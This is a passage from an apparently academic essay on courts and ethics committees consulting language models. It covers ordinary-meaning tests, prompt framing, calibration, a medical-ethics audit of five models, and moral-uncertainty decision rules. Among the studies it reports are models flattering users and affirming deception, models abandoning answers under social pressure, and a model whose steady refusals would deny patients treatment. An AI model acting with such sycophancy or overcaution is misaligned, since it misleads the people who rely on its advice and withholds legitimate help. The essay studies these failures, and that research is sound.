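The researchers also compared the models with more than 1,300 native English speakers who had judged the same disputes. GPT-4's answers were the closest to theirs. When the researchers used the human answers to set the cut-off between yes and no, GPT-4's answers to the plain question predicted the majority's view 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always predicting "covered". On Belinda's paint, GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people did. Purushothama and colleagues describe a 2026 follow-up in which GPT-5's answers were fairly steady across wordings when it reasoned first, but still did not correlate well with people's.

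Other studies are more favourable. In *Traditional and Computational Canons*, Eric Martínez used disputes about word meaning from real cases and found that leading models predicted how people would understand the words as well as judges did, but no better. Kruse (2026) had GPT-4o simulate the 2,835 respondents to an earlier survey about what counts as a vehicle, and its answers did not differ significantly from theirs. The best models may soon be about as good as a judge's intuition on word meaning, although the insurance disputes suggest that this will vary with the kind of case.

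Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein conclude in *Generative Misinterpretation* that language models are "not yet fit for use in judicial chambers". They re-examined examples that supporters had offered, including the trampoline case, and found that small changes to a model, its settings or its prompt could alter the result, which they call a reliability gap. They also describe an epistemic gap, which would remain even if the answers never varied. A survey that asked thousands of breakfast-cereal buyers how hot the sun is might get very consistent results, but it would measure the buyers' beliefs rather than the sun's temperature. GPT-5's steadier answers help to close the reliability gap, but supporters can close the epistemic gap only by showing that a model's answers match what readers of a law actually understand.

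*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) observes that a judge who asks a model for a word's ordinary meaning assumes that one correct answer exists and that the model can supply it. Most critics attack the second assumption, but the first is also doubtful for words that express contested values. It is at least plausible for "landscaping", because researchers can ask people how they use the word, but a survey on the meaning of "cruel" in a case like Albert Trop's would find only that people disagree.

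### Judges and their own framing

Human judges are sensitive to framing too. Irrelevant details about the parties influenced them in the strip-search and war crimes experiments, and Posner and Saran found GPT-4o harder to sway. Supreme Court lawyers work hard on the wording of the question before the court, which suggests that wording matters. Coan and Surden accept that the question is always how models compare with people, and that models will do better at some tasks.

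This is a good answer to people who reject models merely because prompts can influence them, but it doesn't help formalists, who wanted to use models because judges are easily influenced.

A stronger reply is that a prompt can be a public record. If a judge publishes her prompt, the model's version and every answer she received, the losing side can change one fact and see whether the answer changes. Nobody can do that with Earl Warren's deliberations. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) adds that a model's uncertainty can be measured, so courts can learn when to distrust it. In one well-known test, Jonathan Choi had a model reword each of five contract disputes 2,000 times. The paper criticizes the test for reporting how widely the answers spread but not how often the verdict changed, which is what matters to the parties.

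Publishing the prompt would improve on much current practice. Judges who apply "original meaning" rarely specify how much of the public had to share that meaning. If a published prompt sets the threshold at 75%, the other side can ask why it wasn't 60%.

But a judge who tries several prompts until one gives the answer she wants may publish only that last one. Kruse proposes to prevent this with an "Ordinary Meaning Bot" whose prompt users cannot change. Whoever wrote the locked prompt would then make the framing choice for every court that used it. That could be an improvement if a public body wrote the prompt after open debate, as courts already do with some of their procedural rules.

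A locked prompt would not stop judges from choosing when to use the tool. Coan and Surden expect justices to delegate more to a model whose results they like and less to one whose results they dislike. If so, the justices' values will still drive the outcomes through their choice of which cases to delegate. A rule fixing in advance which questions go to the model would limit this, but the people writing it could look at the model's usual answers first.

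Checking a judge's work by rerunning her prompt also requires the model to still be available. Suttle and Lillis began their experiments with Gemini 3 Pro but had to finish with its successor because Google had withdrawn the first model. An appeal can easily take longer than those experiments did, so a court that relied on a company's model would need the right to keep a working copy until the case was over.

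## Whether AI answers convey false certainty

A model's stated confidence is the figure it gives when someone asks how sure it is, and its stability is how often it gives the same answer when someone repeats or rewords the question. Either can be high when the other is low, and both can differ from a judge's own confidence after reading the answer, which is what affects the ruling. Suppose a court that keeps its own copy of a model runs the same prompt a hundred times, and each time the model answers that a punishment is cruel and puts its confidence at 95%. The judge may well feel that the question is settled, but she would be treating stated confidence and stability as the same thing.

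### What 80% confidence would mean

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if her stated confidence matches how often she is right. For example, it rains on about eight in ten of the days for which she gives an 80% chance. A court could check the calibration of a model that predicts whether defendants will return for trial. But value questions such as the one in *Trop v. Dulles* have no agreed answers, so nobody can count how often a model that reports 80% confidence is right about them.

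Most researchers who test models on moral questions compare the models' verdicts with a reference answer, which might come from a crowd or from experts. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested models on moral questions. Researchers made this comparison in 52 of the papers, checked whether the verdicts were consistent in 28, and checked whether a reasonable person could hold the verdicts in only 10.

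When a question has no answer key, a model's confidence could be judged against the spread of informed opinion. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) argues that the usual measures of calibration don't apply where people disagree, and proposes comparing a model's confidence with the distribution of human judgments. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) gives the example of a skin lesion that some dermatologists would call malignant and others benign. The model's confidence in each label should then match the share of experts who would choose it. If 60 experts in 100 would say "malignant", a model that reports 95% confidence in that label is overconfident, even if the lesion turns out to be malignant.

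Comparing a model's stated confidence with how expert opinion divides makes the figure checkable, but it turns a moral judgment into a prediction about experts. The result also depends on whom the researchers ask, since judges, philosophers and deserters would probably split differently over a punishment. Even a unanimous panel can be wrong, and a model that matched it would report a shared prejudice with full confidence. The comparison is better at detecting when a model overstates agreement. A model that reports 95% confidence when informed people divide evenly has misdescribed the state of opinion, whichever side is right.

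A model can easily hide how much judges disagree about sentences. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude with those from 123 retired judges in two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did. People who want consistent courts will welcome that, but a judge who asks one of these models for a sentence several times will get a narrow range of answers and may not realize how widely her colleagues would differ.

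### Sixty dilemmas and five models

The fullest test of confidence and stability on questions like these comes from medicine. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 short dilemmas about clinical practice, medical technology, research ethics and public health. For each dilemma, the models had to answer yes or no to a proposed action, give a reason and state their confidence from 0 to 1. The researchers ran each dilemma three times on each model, with identical wording and at the setting that minimizes randomness. They deliberately set no correct answers.

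| Model | Answered yes | Same answer in all three runs | Median stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.4% | 85% | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.4% | 100% | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 38.9% | 95% | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.9% | 90% | 0.95 |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.7% | 100% | 0.80 |

Every model typically reported at least "reasonably high" confidence, which the prompt defined as 0.70 to 0.89, with 0.90 to 0.99 as "very high". Yet the models disagreed on 27 of the 59 dilemmas that all five answered. (Claude refused to answer the remaining one.) They split four to one on 19 of those 27 and three to two on the other eight. On average, pairs of models agreed 79% of the time.

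Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta and the oldest of the five, accounts for much of the disagreement. It was the odd one out in 13 of the 19 cases, nearly always because it rejected an action the other four approved. The four stronger models still split among themselves on 14 of the 59 dilemmas, about a quarter. They approved proposed actions at similar rates, with no statistically significant differences, so they disagreed more about which actions to approve than about how many.

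Two models can also be perfectly stable on opposite answers. Claude said yes to 25 dilemmas and Llama to 10, and neither ever changed its answer between runs. So on at least 15 dilemmas, Claude said yes all three times and Llama said no all three times. A hospital that tested either model alone would have found nothing to worry about. Llama's weakness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because on three dilemmas Claude said yes every time while all four other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini, favored no.

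Stated confidence was also a poor guide to how consistently a model answered. Gemini stated the highest confidence of the five models but gave mixed answers to six dilemmas. DeepSeek stated the second highest and gave mixed answers to nine. Claude stated the lowest and gave no mixed answers.

Running the same words three times is an easy test of stability. The dilemmas were also not much like real consultations. Their median length was 18 words, so a human adviser would have wanted to ask several questions before answering. None of the researchers who built the set was a trained ethicist. They rated 17 of the dilemmas easy, but the models split on nine of those, about the same proportion as for the hard ones. The models disagreed most often on research ethics, where they split on seven of nine dilemmas, compared with two of ten in public health. These groups are too small for a firm ranking,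 but a research ethics committee might reasonably take the result as a reason to try more than one model.

Agreement between models can mislead as well. Mitsuyama and colleagues examined seven of the dilemmas on which every model said no, and found that the models' main reasons differed materially on two. An earlier study, *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu, Carr and colleagues, 2025), gives a stronger reason for caution. Five physicians and three models that were current in 2024 answered the same 44 cases about patient autonomy. In one case, a 79-year-old man with chest pain and a past heart attack turns away the ambulance crew that his wife has called. The models largely agreed with one another, and so did the physicians, but the models matched the physicians' majority answer in only 22 to 27 of the 44 cases. A doctor who consulted all three models might have taken their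 agreement as confirmation of an answer that most of the physicians did not give.

Some of that gap came from clear mistakes. Gemini at first approved non-urgent surgery on a nine-year-old whom a teacher had brought to hospital, and mentioned the need for a guardian's consent only after the researchers reworded the question. With reworked prompts, the models matched the physicians in 38 to 40 cases, but Mugu and colleagues had kept revising the prompts until they could resolve no more disagreements. The final figures therefore show that people who know the answer they want can get a model to give it. This is useful for training a tool, but it doesn't help a committee that is still looking for the answer.

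### A verdict that comes with reasons

In a classic psychology experiment, people give obviously wrong answers because everyone else in the room has done so. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) adapted it to moral decisions. They gave 165 participants 18 trolley-type dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A control group answered alone. The other participants first heard an answer, which went against the usual view on 12 of the dilemmas. One group heard the answers from actors posing as fellow participants on a video call. Two more groups heard recordings of a robotic voice, which they believed was an AI. One of these groups heard only the answers, and the other also heard a sentence or two of moral reasoning.

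The AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the human majority did, and clearly more than the AI that gave bare answers. On the researchers' index, where a lower number means more conformity, the human majority scored 1.12, the AI with reasons 1.23 and the AI without them 1.56. People who conformed to the AI's answers also seem to have believed them. Spoken answers differed from what participants wrote on a private form 56% of the time for those who faced a human majority, but 2.6% of the time for those who heard the AI's reasons. One of them told an interviewer that the AI had made things clearer but that the decision was entirely their own.

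Each group had only about 41 people, and the paper is unclear about which answers the index uses as its baseline, so the order of the groups is more informative than the scores. The study also can't show that anyone was misled, because an unusual answer to a trolley problem isn't necessarily wrong, and people ought to respond to reasons. Still, one or two sentences of philosophy were enough to produce the effect, and the researchers had written them for answers they chose in advance. That is awkward for advocates of AI advisers, who want models to explain their answers so that judges can assess the explanations.

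Conversation may have more lasting effects. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated a set of moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to change their minds and four with a neutral one. The persuading chatbot made people stricter or more lenient, whichever the researchers had chosen, by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, a large effect. Two weeks later the shift had grown to between 1.0 and 2.1. The neutral chatbot had no effect. Participants found the two equally convincing and did not notice that one was trying to persuade them.

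The sample was small, and a court is unlikely to instruct its adviser to persuade the judge. But a model can favour one side without such an instruction. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) describes two preregistered studies in which models with a built-in moral leaning also influenced their users' moral inclinations. The chats in the chatbot experiment changed how people rated the conduct but not their views on punishment, which is more reassuring for judges.

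### Judges and other professionals

Judges have training and experience that most participants in these studies lack, and they expect people to try to persuade them. In *The art of judging in the era of AI*, Schwartz (2026), who is a judge, doubts that this is enough protection and describes a risk of "discretion flattening", which arises even when a model makes no mistake. Suppose the law tells a judge to balance five factors but doesn't specify their weights. A model summarizes the factors accurately and explains why, on balance, one result is preferable. The explanation reads like a calculation, so the judge may not notice that someone had to choose the weights, or that a colleague could properly have chosen others.

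Schwartz concedes that a forceful brief can have the same effect, but argues that people tend to trust such analysis more when it comes from a machine. She cites experiments at the Wharton School in which access to AI improved people's performance when the AI was right and worsened it when the AI was wrong. Using the AI made participants more confident either way.

The best evidence on legal professionals only partly supports her. Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025), in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals’ Trust in Algorithms*, surveyed 1,019 Americans who had worked in the law or the police. In the first experiment, participants read short profiles of defendants and estimated how likely each was to commit another felony within two years. They then saw another estimate and could revise their own. Participants were told that this advice came from an algorithm, an experienced judge or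 the average of a survey of people like themselves. The advice was the same whichever source was named.

The researchers measured the weight each person gave the advice by how far their estimate moved towards it. Someone who moved from 40% to 50% after seeing advice of 60% gave it a weight of 0.5. About 79% of participants gave the advice less than half weight, whether it came from the algorithm or the judge, so most were not deferring to either. Participants gave the algorithm about 6% more weight than the judge. People's stated views of algorithms poorly predicted what they did. One participant changed every estimate to match the algorithm's, then wrote that algorithms "aren't super reliable for human behaviors".

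The algorithm lost its advantage when the question was how much punishment a defendant deserved. In another experiment, a first offender had pleaded guilty to conspiring to transport cocaine. The guidelines suggested 5 to 15 years, but an adviser recommended two years. Participants chose sentences about equally close to the recommendation whether it came from an algorithm or an experienced judge, but closer to it when it came from a probation officer or a prosecutor. A prosecutor who recommends leniency may be especially persuasive because leniency goes against the prosecutor's usual role.

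Fewer than 3% of the participants in Kennedy and colleagues' survey were judges. The survey finished in mid-November 2022, weeks before ChatGPT appeared, and their algorithm supplied only a number. If Venerina and colleagues are right that giving reasons greatly increases an AI's influence on moral decisions, a language model that explains its recommended sentence might have more effect on the same people.

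Earlier evidence from real courts is mixed. It concerns risk scores, which are also bare numbers. In Virginia, software scored offenders' risk of reoffending and recommended alternatives to jail for those at low risk. A study of more than 50,000 convictions, described in Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, found that the recommendations made low-risk offenders 16% more likely to avoid jail for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. Kennedy and colleagues cite other research in which an AI tool had little effect on judges' decisions. A number may still influence a judge who means to ignore it. *Man and machine* (2026) lists several experiments in which jurors or judges showed anchoring, a tendency to stay close to a figure they have already seen.

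Mehmood and colleagues print the hidden instructions sent with every question judges asked JudgeGPT in its Pakistani trial. The instructions told the model to be helpful, to rely on current Pakistani law and to cite only the cases it had received, but not to point out when the law left the decision to the judge. A tool set up this way can answer a value question without identifying it as one, though the trial did not measure the tool's influence on such questions.

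### Agreement that confirms nothing

A judge who has formed a view may ask a model whether it is sound, and she will naturally feel surer if the model agrees. But its agreement supports her view only if it would have been less likely to agree with the opposite one. If a sycophantic model would agree with either view nine times out of ten, its agreement is no evidence for hers, though it can make her opinion seem independently supported.

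AI models often convey false certainty when they give moral advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when the user mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, a sycophantic model left users more convinced that they were right, less willing to repair the relationship, and more trusting of the model. Developers use people's ratings to train models, so users who reward agreement can make the problem worse. These users were asking about their own conflicts. A judge has less pride at stake in a dispute between strangers, though that may change once she has drafted an opinion.

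The models in the medical audit had no user whose views could sway them, so a court can learn only a limited amount from their consistency. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never changed its answer in that audit, but in Suttle and Lillis's tests on divided appeals, it changed sides more than half the time when someone argued against its earlier answer. A court that checked only whether the model repeated its answer would not have learned how often it changed sides when challenged.

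Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested whether models give way to pressure without being given an argument. They put factual and moral questions to nine models, most of them from 2024, then told the models that experts or most people favoured a particular answer. On moral questions, under the strongest pressure, the models abandoned 37% of answers that matched the answer key and corrected 37% of those that didn't. On factual questions, they were somewhat more likely to move towards the right answer (40%) than away from it (32%). Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't tell good pressure from bad on moral questions.

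That conclusion is shaky, because before any pressure the models had matched the moral answer key only 50% of the time on questions with two options. If a model's answers have no relation to the key, pressure towards the key and pressure away from it will almost automatically have similar effects. The questions or their labels may be faulty. Some models gave way easily, and that finding doesn't depend on the key. GPT-4o-mini gave way in more than 60% of cases and the larger GPT-4o in about 15%. Even when a model had put a probability above 0.9 on its first answer to a moral question and that answer matched the key, misleading pressure changed it 41% of the time.

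Sycophancy is harder to define on contested value questions. *ELEPHANT* (2025) points out that people seeking personal advice often state no belief that a researcher could check, so the usual tests for sycophancy don't work. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) adds that the same sympathetic reply can be good manners in one conversation and flattery in another. A model that changes its view of a punishment after hearing the judge's reasons may have learned something from them. The best sign of sycophancy is a change that follows the user's mood or status rather than the argument. *SyPS* (2026) found that models respond to such cues, including signs of confidence, distress or a wish for approval. It warns that a test with one neutral prompt may underestimate the problem, because real users seldom write neutrally. A judge might signal confidence, for example, by beginning with "I'm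 fairly confident that".

### The cost of hedging

The simplest way to prevent false certainty would be to have a model always express doubt, but one drawback is that people may ignore its answers. A hospital ethics committee that must advise a family by the evening gets little help from a paragraph saying that thoughtful people disagree. If every reply contains that paragraph, members can't use it to tell which answers need more caution, and they will soon stop reading it.

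Hedging can also make a clear wrong look like an open question. Suppose researchers want to give psychiatric patients an experimental drug without telling them, and a committee member asks a model whether that is acceptable. An answer that lists considerations on both sides without reaching a conclusion would misrepresent how settled the matter is, as would an answer given with 95% confidence on a question that divides experts.

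*Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) proposes that a model should answer only when its confidence is close to the spread of human opinion, and abstain when it is overconfident about something on which people disagree. This would prevent the worst overstatements, but the model would also abstain on many of the questions for which a judge most wants a critic. The rule suits a system that issues verdicts better than one that supplies objections, since a model can offer a good objection without being confident of any verdict.

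Abstaining and refusing have consequences too, even when they look cautious. A committee that followed Llama's steady "no" in the medical audit would have turned down most of the actions that doctors, researchers and health officials proposed, and some patients would have gone without treatment.

Doubt is most useful when it is specific. "Reasonable people disagree" gives a committee nothing to examine. If an AI's answer includes the priority it depends on, such as putting a patient's refusal above the chance of saving his life, members can consider whether they share that priority. They can also see when no serious value supports the opposite answer, as in the case of the secret drug trial.

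### Asking for the opposing case

A judge can ask an AI for the opposing case by adding a line to her prompt. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) tested something similar by asking 130 people, 56 younger and 74 older, to judge two versions of the trolley problem, then showing them ChatGPT's arguments against their decisions. Some reversed their judgments, and the two age groups differed in how readily they did so. People's general trust in AI and their experience with language models did not predict their response, so sceptical or experienced judges may be swayed too.

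This shows that counterarguments change minds, but not that they correct false certainty. Someone who reads a paragraph and switches from one confident answer to its opposite is just as overconfident as before. Giving a judge a single counterargument to their view also leaves out the reply to that counterargument. Asking for both sides helps with this, but Suttle and Lillis found that the order of the arguments can affect a model's verdict, and Re suspects that it affects readers too.

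Kim and Flanigan tried two instructions, and neither made models better at distinguishing good pressure from bad. Asking models to reason before answering made them give way more often to both kinds. Telling them to judge independently of what others think made them give way less often to both.

*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) reports that telling models to be more receptive to a user's perspective could also make them more deferential. When researchers first anchored each model to its own independent judgment, its replies engaged much more with the user's view and kept that independence. A judge can do something similar to avoid hearing her own opinion repeated. She can ask for the model's assessment before revealing hers, and keep that first answer to compare with later ones.

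Developers can also train a model to be less sycophantic, but the training may make it too critical. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) describes one training method and reports over-criticalness alongside sycophancy, since a model that finds fault with everyone is no more reliable than one that praises everyone. The researchers say their results show less sycophancy relative to the judgments they chose as targets, but don't establish what the best reply would be. On a contested question, developers have to decide whose judgments to use before they can say a model agrees too much.

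Tests of these remedies should measure confidence as well as verdicts, because counting only changed verdicts would miss some effects. For example, a judge who reads the best case against her ruling may rightly keep it but see for the first time why a colleague would dissent.

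## How to decide when unsure which moral view is right

A judge who has read the best case against her ruling may still think she is right but be less sure, say 60% confident. She could decide as though she were certain, or she could take into account the 40% chance that she is wrong. Cox (2023) argues in *The Uncertain Judge* that it is sometimes rational to go against the view one thinks most likely to be right. In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox applies the argument to machines. Building a machine to decide cases usually means fixing one standard in advance, and Cox argues that people who are unsure which standard is right make a mistake if they just pick one.

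Lawyers may reply that the law already tells judges how to handle doubt, for instance by ruling on narrow grounds or deferring to the legislature. Cox answers that these doctrines belong to the theories of judging that the judge is unsure about. What the correct theory requires of her is a separate question from what it is rational for her to do while she doesn't know which theory is correct.

### One law, two views

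Suppose a law takes citizenship away from deserters, and a judge must uphold it or strike it down. Her credence in a view is her degree of belief in it, expressed as a probability. She has a credence of 0.6 in view A, which tells judges to leave such penalties to the legislature, and 0.4 in view B, which tells them to strike down cruel ones. Each view scores both rulings:

| Ruling | View A (credence 0.6) | View B (credence 0.4) | Expected value |
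|---|---|---|---|
| Uphold | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Strike down | 8 | 10 | 8.8 |

If she follows the view she favours, she upholds the law. The expected value of each option is the average of its scores under the two views, weighted by her credences. Upholding the law has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and striking it down has one of 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 10 = 8.8, so on this measure she should strike it down.

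The two methods lead to different rulings because the choice matters more on view B, where the rulings are 10 points apart, than on view A, where they are 2 points apart. A judge who simply follows A takes a 40% risk of committing a grave wrong to avoid a slight one.

Cox also objects that following one view alone can allow a judge to choose a dominated option. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every view the judge takes seriously and better on at least one. If both rulings scored 10 on A and B's scores stayed the same, a judge following A alone could choose either. But striking down the law would be just as good on A and much better on B, so upholding it would risk a serious wrong for no possible gain.

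The dominance objection is very hard to reject, since it holds even if her credence in B is tiny. But it applies only when the favoured view ranks the options exactly equally, and someone who wants to follow that view could use the next most likely one to break ties. The objection about stakes affects far more cases, so Cox's argument mostly depends on it.

### Comparing points on different scales

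The calculation assumed that a point on A's scale is worth the same as a point on B's, but nothing in either view supports that. Multiplying both of B's scores by any positive number k doesn't change how B ranks the rulings or why. The expected value of upholding the law stays at 6, because B gives that ruling a score of zero. The expected value of striking it down becomes 4.8 + 4k, which is more than 6 only if k is more than 0.3. With the same facts and the same credences, she would therefore strike the law down if k is 1 and uphold it if k is 0.2.

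The central unsolved difficulty is comparing stakes across moral views. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) likens the problem to finding an exchange rate between currencies. His example is two forms of utilitarianism, one that aims for the highest total well-being and one that aims for the highest average. In a population of a billion, a policy that makes each person better off by one unit raises the total by a billion units and the average by one. Treating one unit of total well-being as equal to one unit of average well-being would give the average view almost no influence over most choices, but any other rate seems arbitrary. The philosopher John Broome has called the problem "devastating".

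Cox's own example depends heavily on the exchange rate. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Supreme Court struck down racial segregation in public schools, although its precedent in *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896) allowed "separate but equal" facilities. Cox imagines a judge, Diomedes, who is unsure which of three theories of judging is correct. She simplifies all three, and many originalists would reject her version of originalism because they think *Brown* fits theirs.

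| Theory | Diomedes' credence | Abandon *Plessy* | Follow *Plessy* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-law constitutionalism (the law develops case by case) | 0.2 | 8 | 2 |
| Originalism | 0.7 | 3 | 6 |
| Natural law (judges must overturn immoral precedents) | 0.1 | 10 | 0 |

Abandoning *Plessy* has an expected value of 4.7 and following it 4.6, so Diomedes votes to end segregation, contrary to the theory he favours. Cox counts this as a success for the method, though she doesn't claim that the real justices reasoned this way. But if originalism's scores were 5% higher, Diomedes would vote to keep segregation. Cox acknowledges that putting the theories on one scale is a strong assumption, and she does not defend the method as a solution.

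One proposed fix is to rescale the views so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same on each. In the deserter example, shrinking B's gap of 10 points to match A's gap of 2 sets k at 0.2, so the judge upholds the law. When there are only two options and two views that disagree, this fix always favours the view with the higher credence, because it removes the difference in stakes that the scores were supposed to measure.

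### Following the favoured view

Philosophers use the name "My Favourite Theory" for the rule of acting on the moral view one finds most likely to be right. Many people who call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and act accordingly follow this rule without naming it. Its main attraction is that it doesn't require comparing how much is at stake under different moral views. The objection that it ignores the stakes is not persuasive if nobody can say whether they are larger under one view than another.

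The rule has another weakness when there are more than two views. Suppose a judge has a credence of 0.45 in a view that favours upholding a law, and 0.30 and 0.25 in two views that favour striking it down. Under the rule, she would uphold the law, even though she thinks this is 55% likely to be wrong. She could instead choose the option most likely to be right, but that rule also ignores the stakes. In *Why maximize expected choice-worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2020) argue against both rules and hold that a decision maker should consider how much is at stake on each view as well as how likely it is to be correct.

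Gustafsson defended a version of My Favourite Theory with Olle Torpman in 2014, but the 2022 paper argues against the rule without needing an exchange rate between the views. Suppose a judge is evenly split between A and B and is about to read a new argument that will raise her credence in one of them to 0.6, but she doesn't know which. She will then face a case in which upholding a law scores slightly better than striking it down on the view that gained (5 points to 4), but striking it down scores much better on the other view (4 points to 1). If she follows the view she then favours, she will uphold the law whichever view gains.

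If A is correct, there is a 60% chance that the new argument favours A, so her policy has an expected score of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on A's scale. Always striking down would score 4. The result is the same on B's scale if B is correct. She therefore knows before reading the new argument that following her favourite view is the worse policy according to both views.

The case the judge faces depends on what she learns, which is odd, but Gustafsson also gives a more complicated version without this feature. The judge could avoid the trap by fixing a plan beforehand and sticking to it. Gustafsson objects that she would then have to ignore the new argument after reading it, which is not conscientious. A machine whose builders fixed its standard years ago has the same defect, because newer arguments don't change its decisions.

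The argument also defeats the rescaling repair and a rule that treats each view's ranking of the options as a vote. If nobody can compare the stakes, a choice between two options can depend only on which view is more likely. Any rule that doesn't compare them will therefore fail in the same way unless it lets options that are no longer available affect the choice. So the rules that don't use an exchange rate have a serious flaw, and the main alternative needs a rate that nobody knows how to set.

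### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

That alternative, which produced the 8.8 in the deserter example, is to choose the option with the highest average choiceworthiness across the moral views, weighted by credence in each view. An option's choiceworthiness on a view is how strongly that view supports it. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend this rule in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) for cases where the views supply enough information to apply it. The rule satisfies dominance and takes account of stakes.

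The leading objection is that there is no common scale for comparing scores from different moral views. Some views don't give scores at all, and only sort actions into right and wrong or rank them from best to worst.

Another objection is fanaticism, in which a view that the judge thinks very unlikely controls the decision because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. If her credence were 0.99 in A and 0.01 in B, she would still strike down the deserter law if k were more than 19.8. Ignoring views below some level of credence would prevent this, but somebody would have to choose the level, and a judge in 1900 might have used it to dismiss a view that her successors came to accept.

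### The moral parliament

In a moral parliament, each view has delegates in proportion to how likely the judge thinks it is to be right, and the delegates bargain before they vote. *Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023) takes the idea from a 2021 paper by Toby Ord and adapts it for language models. The delegates believe that each proposal's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to offer the minority concessions.

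Bargaining can take account of how much each moral view has at stake without putting the views on a common scale. If A's delegates care little about deserters but a great deal about a tax law, they can give way on the first in return for B's support on the second. Each side only has to compare its own scores for the two issues. But if there is only one yes-or-no question, the delegates have nothing to trade, and A's majority has no reason to give way.

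The main objection is that the result depends on the agenda and the bargaining rules, which somebody has to choose. Trading is also a bad way to run a court, because Albert Trop could fairly complain if he had lost his citizenship in a trade that produced a better ruling on somebody else's taxes.

In the language-model version, three models each answer from a different moral theory and edit one another's answers. In one example, twenty people are stranded on an island with little food. The utilitarian model's answer is to feed people according to how much they can do for the group. After the other two models edit it, the answer gives each person enough food to stay productive and a duty to give away any extra. This is a sensible compromise, but it relies on dividing the food, and citizenship can't be divided.

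To choose its final answer, the system has a model for each theory score every proposal from 0 to 1. It then multiplies each score by the credence in that theory and adds up the results for each proposal. This is the expected-value method again, with a built-in exchange rate that treats full marks from one theory as worth the same as full marks from another. Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the scoring step, on 2023 models, and reduced the error by 57.3% compared with asking a model for a single score. Some of that gain may come from the worked examples in their prompts, which the comparison prompts lacked.

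A judge may be unsure which of these rules to use. If she needs another rule to choose between them, she may doubt that one too, and so on without end. Cox replies that methods for dealing with ordinary risk face the same regress, and people still find them worth improving.

### How much to settle at once

Cox uses "scope of choice" to mean how much to decide at one time. She compares this to eating, where a person can order one dish, take a set menu or adopt a diet. Similarly, a judge can decide one issue, decide one case, or choose a theory of judging on her first day and apply it until she retires.

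The scope can change the result. Suppose that taking away a deserter's citizenship is unconstitutional only if it is a punishment and is also cruel, and that a judge has equal credence in three views:

| View | Is it a punishment? | Is it cruel? | Is it unconstitutional? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |

If a judge decides issue by issue, she finds it two-thirds likely that the law imposes a punishment and two-thirds likely that what it imposes is cruel, so she strikes it down. If she decides the case as a whole, she finds it two-thirds likely that the law is constitutional, so she upholds it. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this paradox for courts with several judges, and Cox points out that it can also arise for a judge sitting alone.

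Cox has no general method for choosing the scope, but she identifies some considerations. Drivers need to settle rules beforehand, such as not swerving for squirrels, because they have no time to think on the road. Courts have more time, and part of their job is to confront hard cases. It is often rational for an unsure judge to wait, since the next case may show that a principle she was happy with has consequences she can't accept. But she can't decide each case entirely on its own, because the reasons she gives in one will commit her in others.

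Deciding many cases by a fixed standard can wrong particular people. Suppose the penalty would leave one deserter stateless, while another has a second nationality. Under View A, the two cases score the same. Under View B, the penalty is much less cruel to the second man, so upholding it scores 8 points instead of 0. With the original credences and k at 1, upholding the penalty in his case has an expected value of 9.2, against 8.8 for striking it down. A judge who weighs both views would therefore rule for the first man and against the second. An AI system built on View A would uphold the penalty for both, however clearly the first man's lawyer explained the difference.

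Cox thinks a machine that asks questions case by case, as in an assistance game, avoids part of this objection. The scope becomes narrow again, because the person answering can respond to what is at stake for the man in front of her. The other part of the objection remains, because she is herself unsure which moral view is right and has no exchange rate for comparing the stakes under different views. Engineers also tend to treat people's choices as evidence of their goals, but Cox notes that what people choose often differs from what they ought to want.

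### Whether language models have a fixed standard

To keep her argument simple, Cox imagines a judge, Chief Justice Robot, that follows programmed rules. She extends the argument to systems that learn from data because their builders still choose a goal and then leave the system to pursue it. She compares this to hiring a babysitter and shouting instructions on the way out.

Large language models only loosely fit the description of a machine committed to a single view. Their training goals are not theories of how to decide cases, and they are given such a theory only if the prompt supplies one. When Coan and Surden described originalism to two models in two different ways, they got opposite answers on abortion, which a machine committed to a single view would not give.

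The models fit her description well in another respect, because training takes place before anyone knows the details of a case and affects every court that uses the model. In the medical audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered identically worded questions consistently, as if it were applying a fixed standard. But nobody had written such a standard down, so a court could not read it as it can read the rules of Chief Justice Robot.

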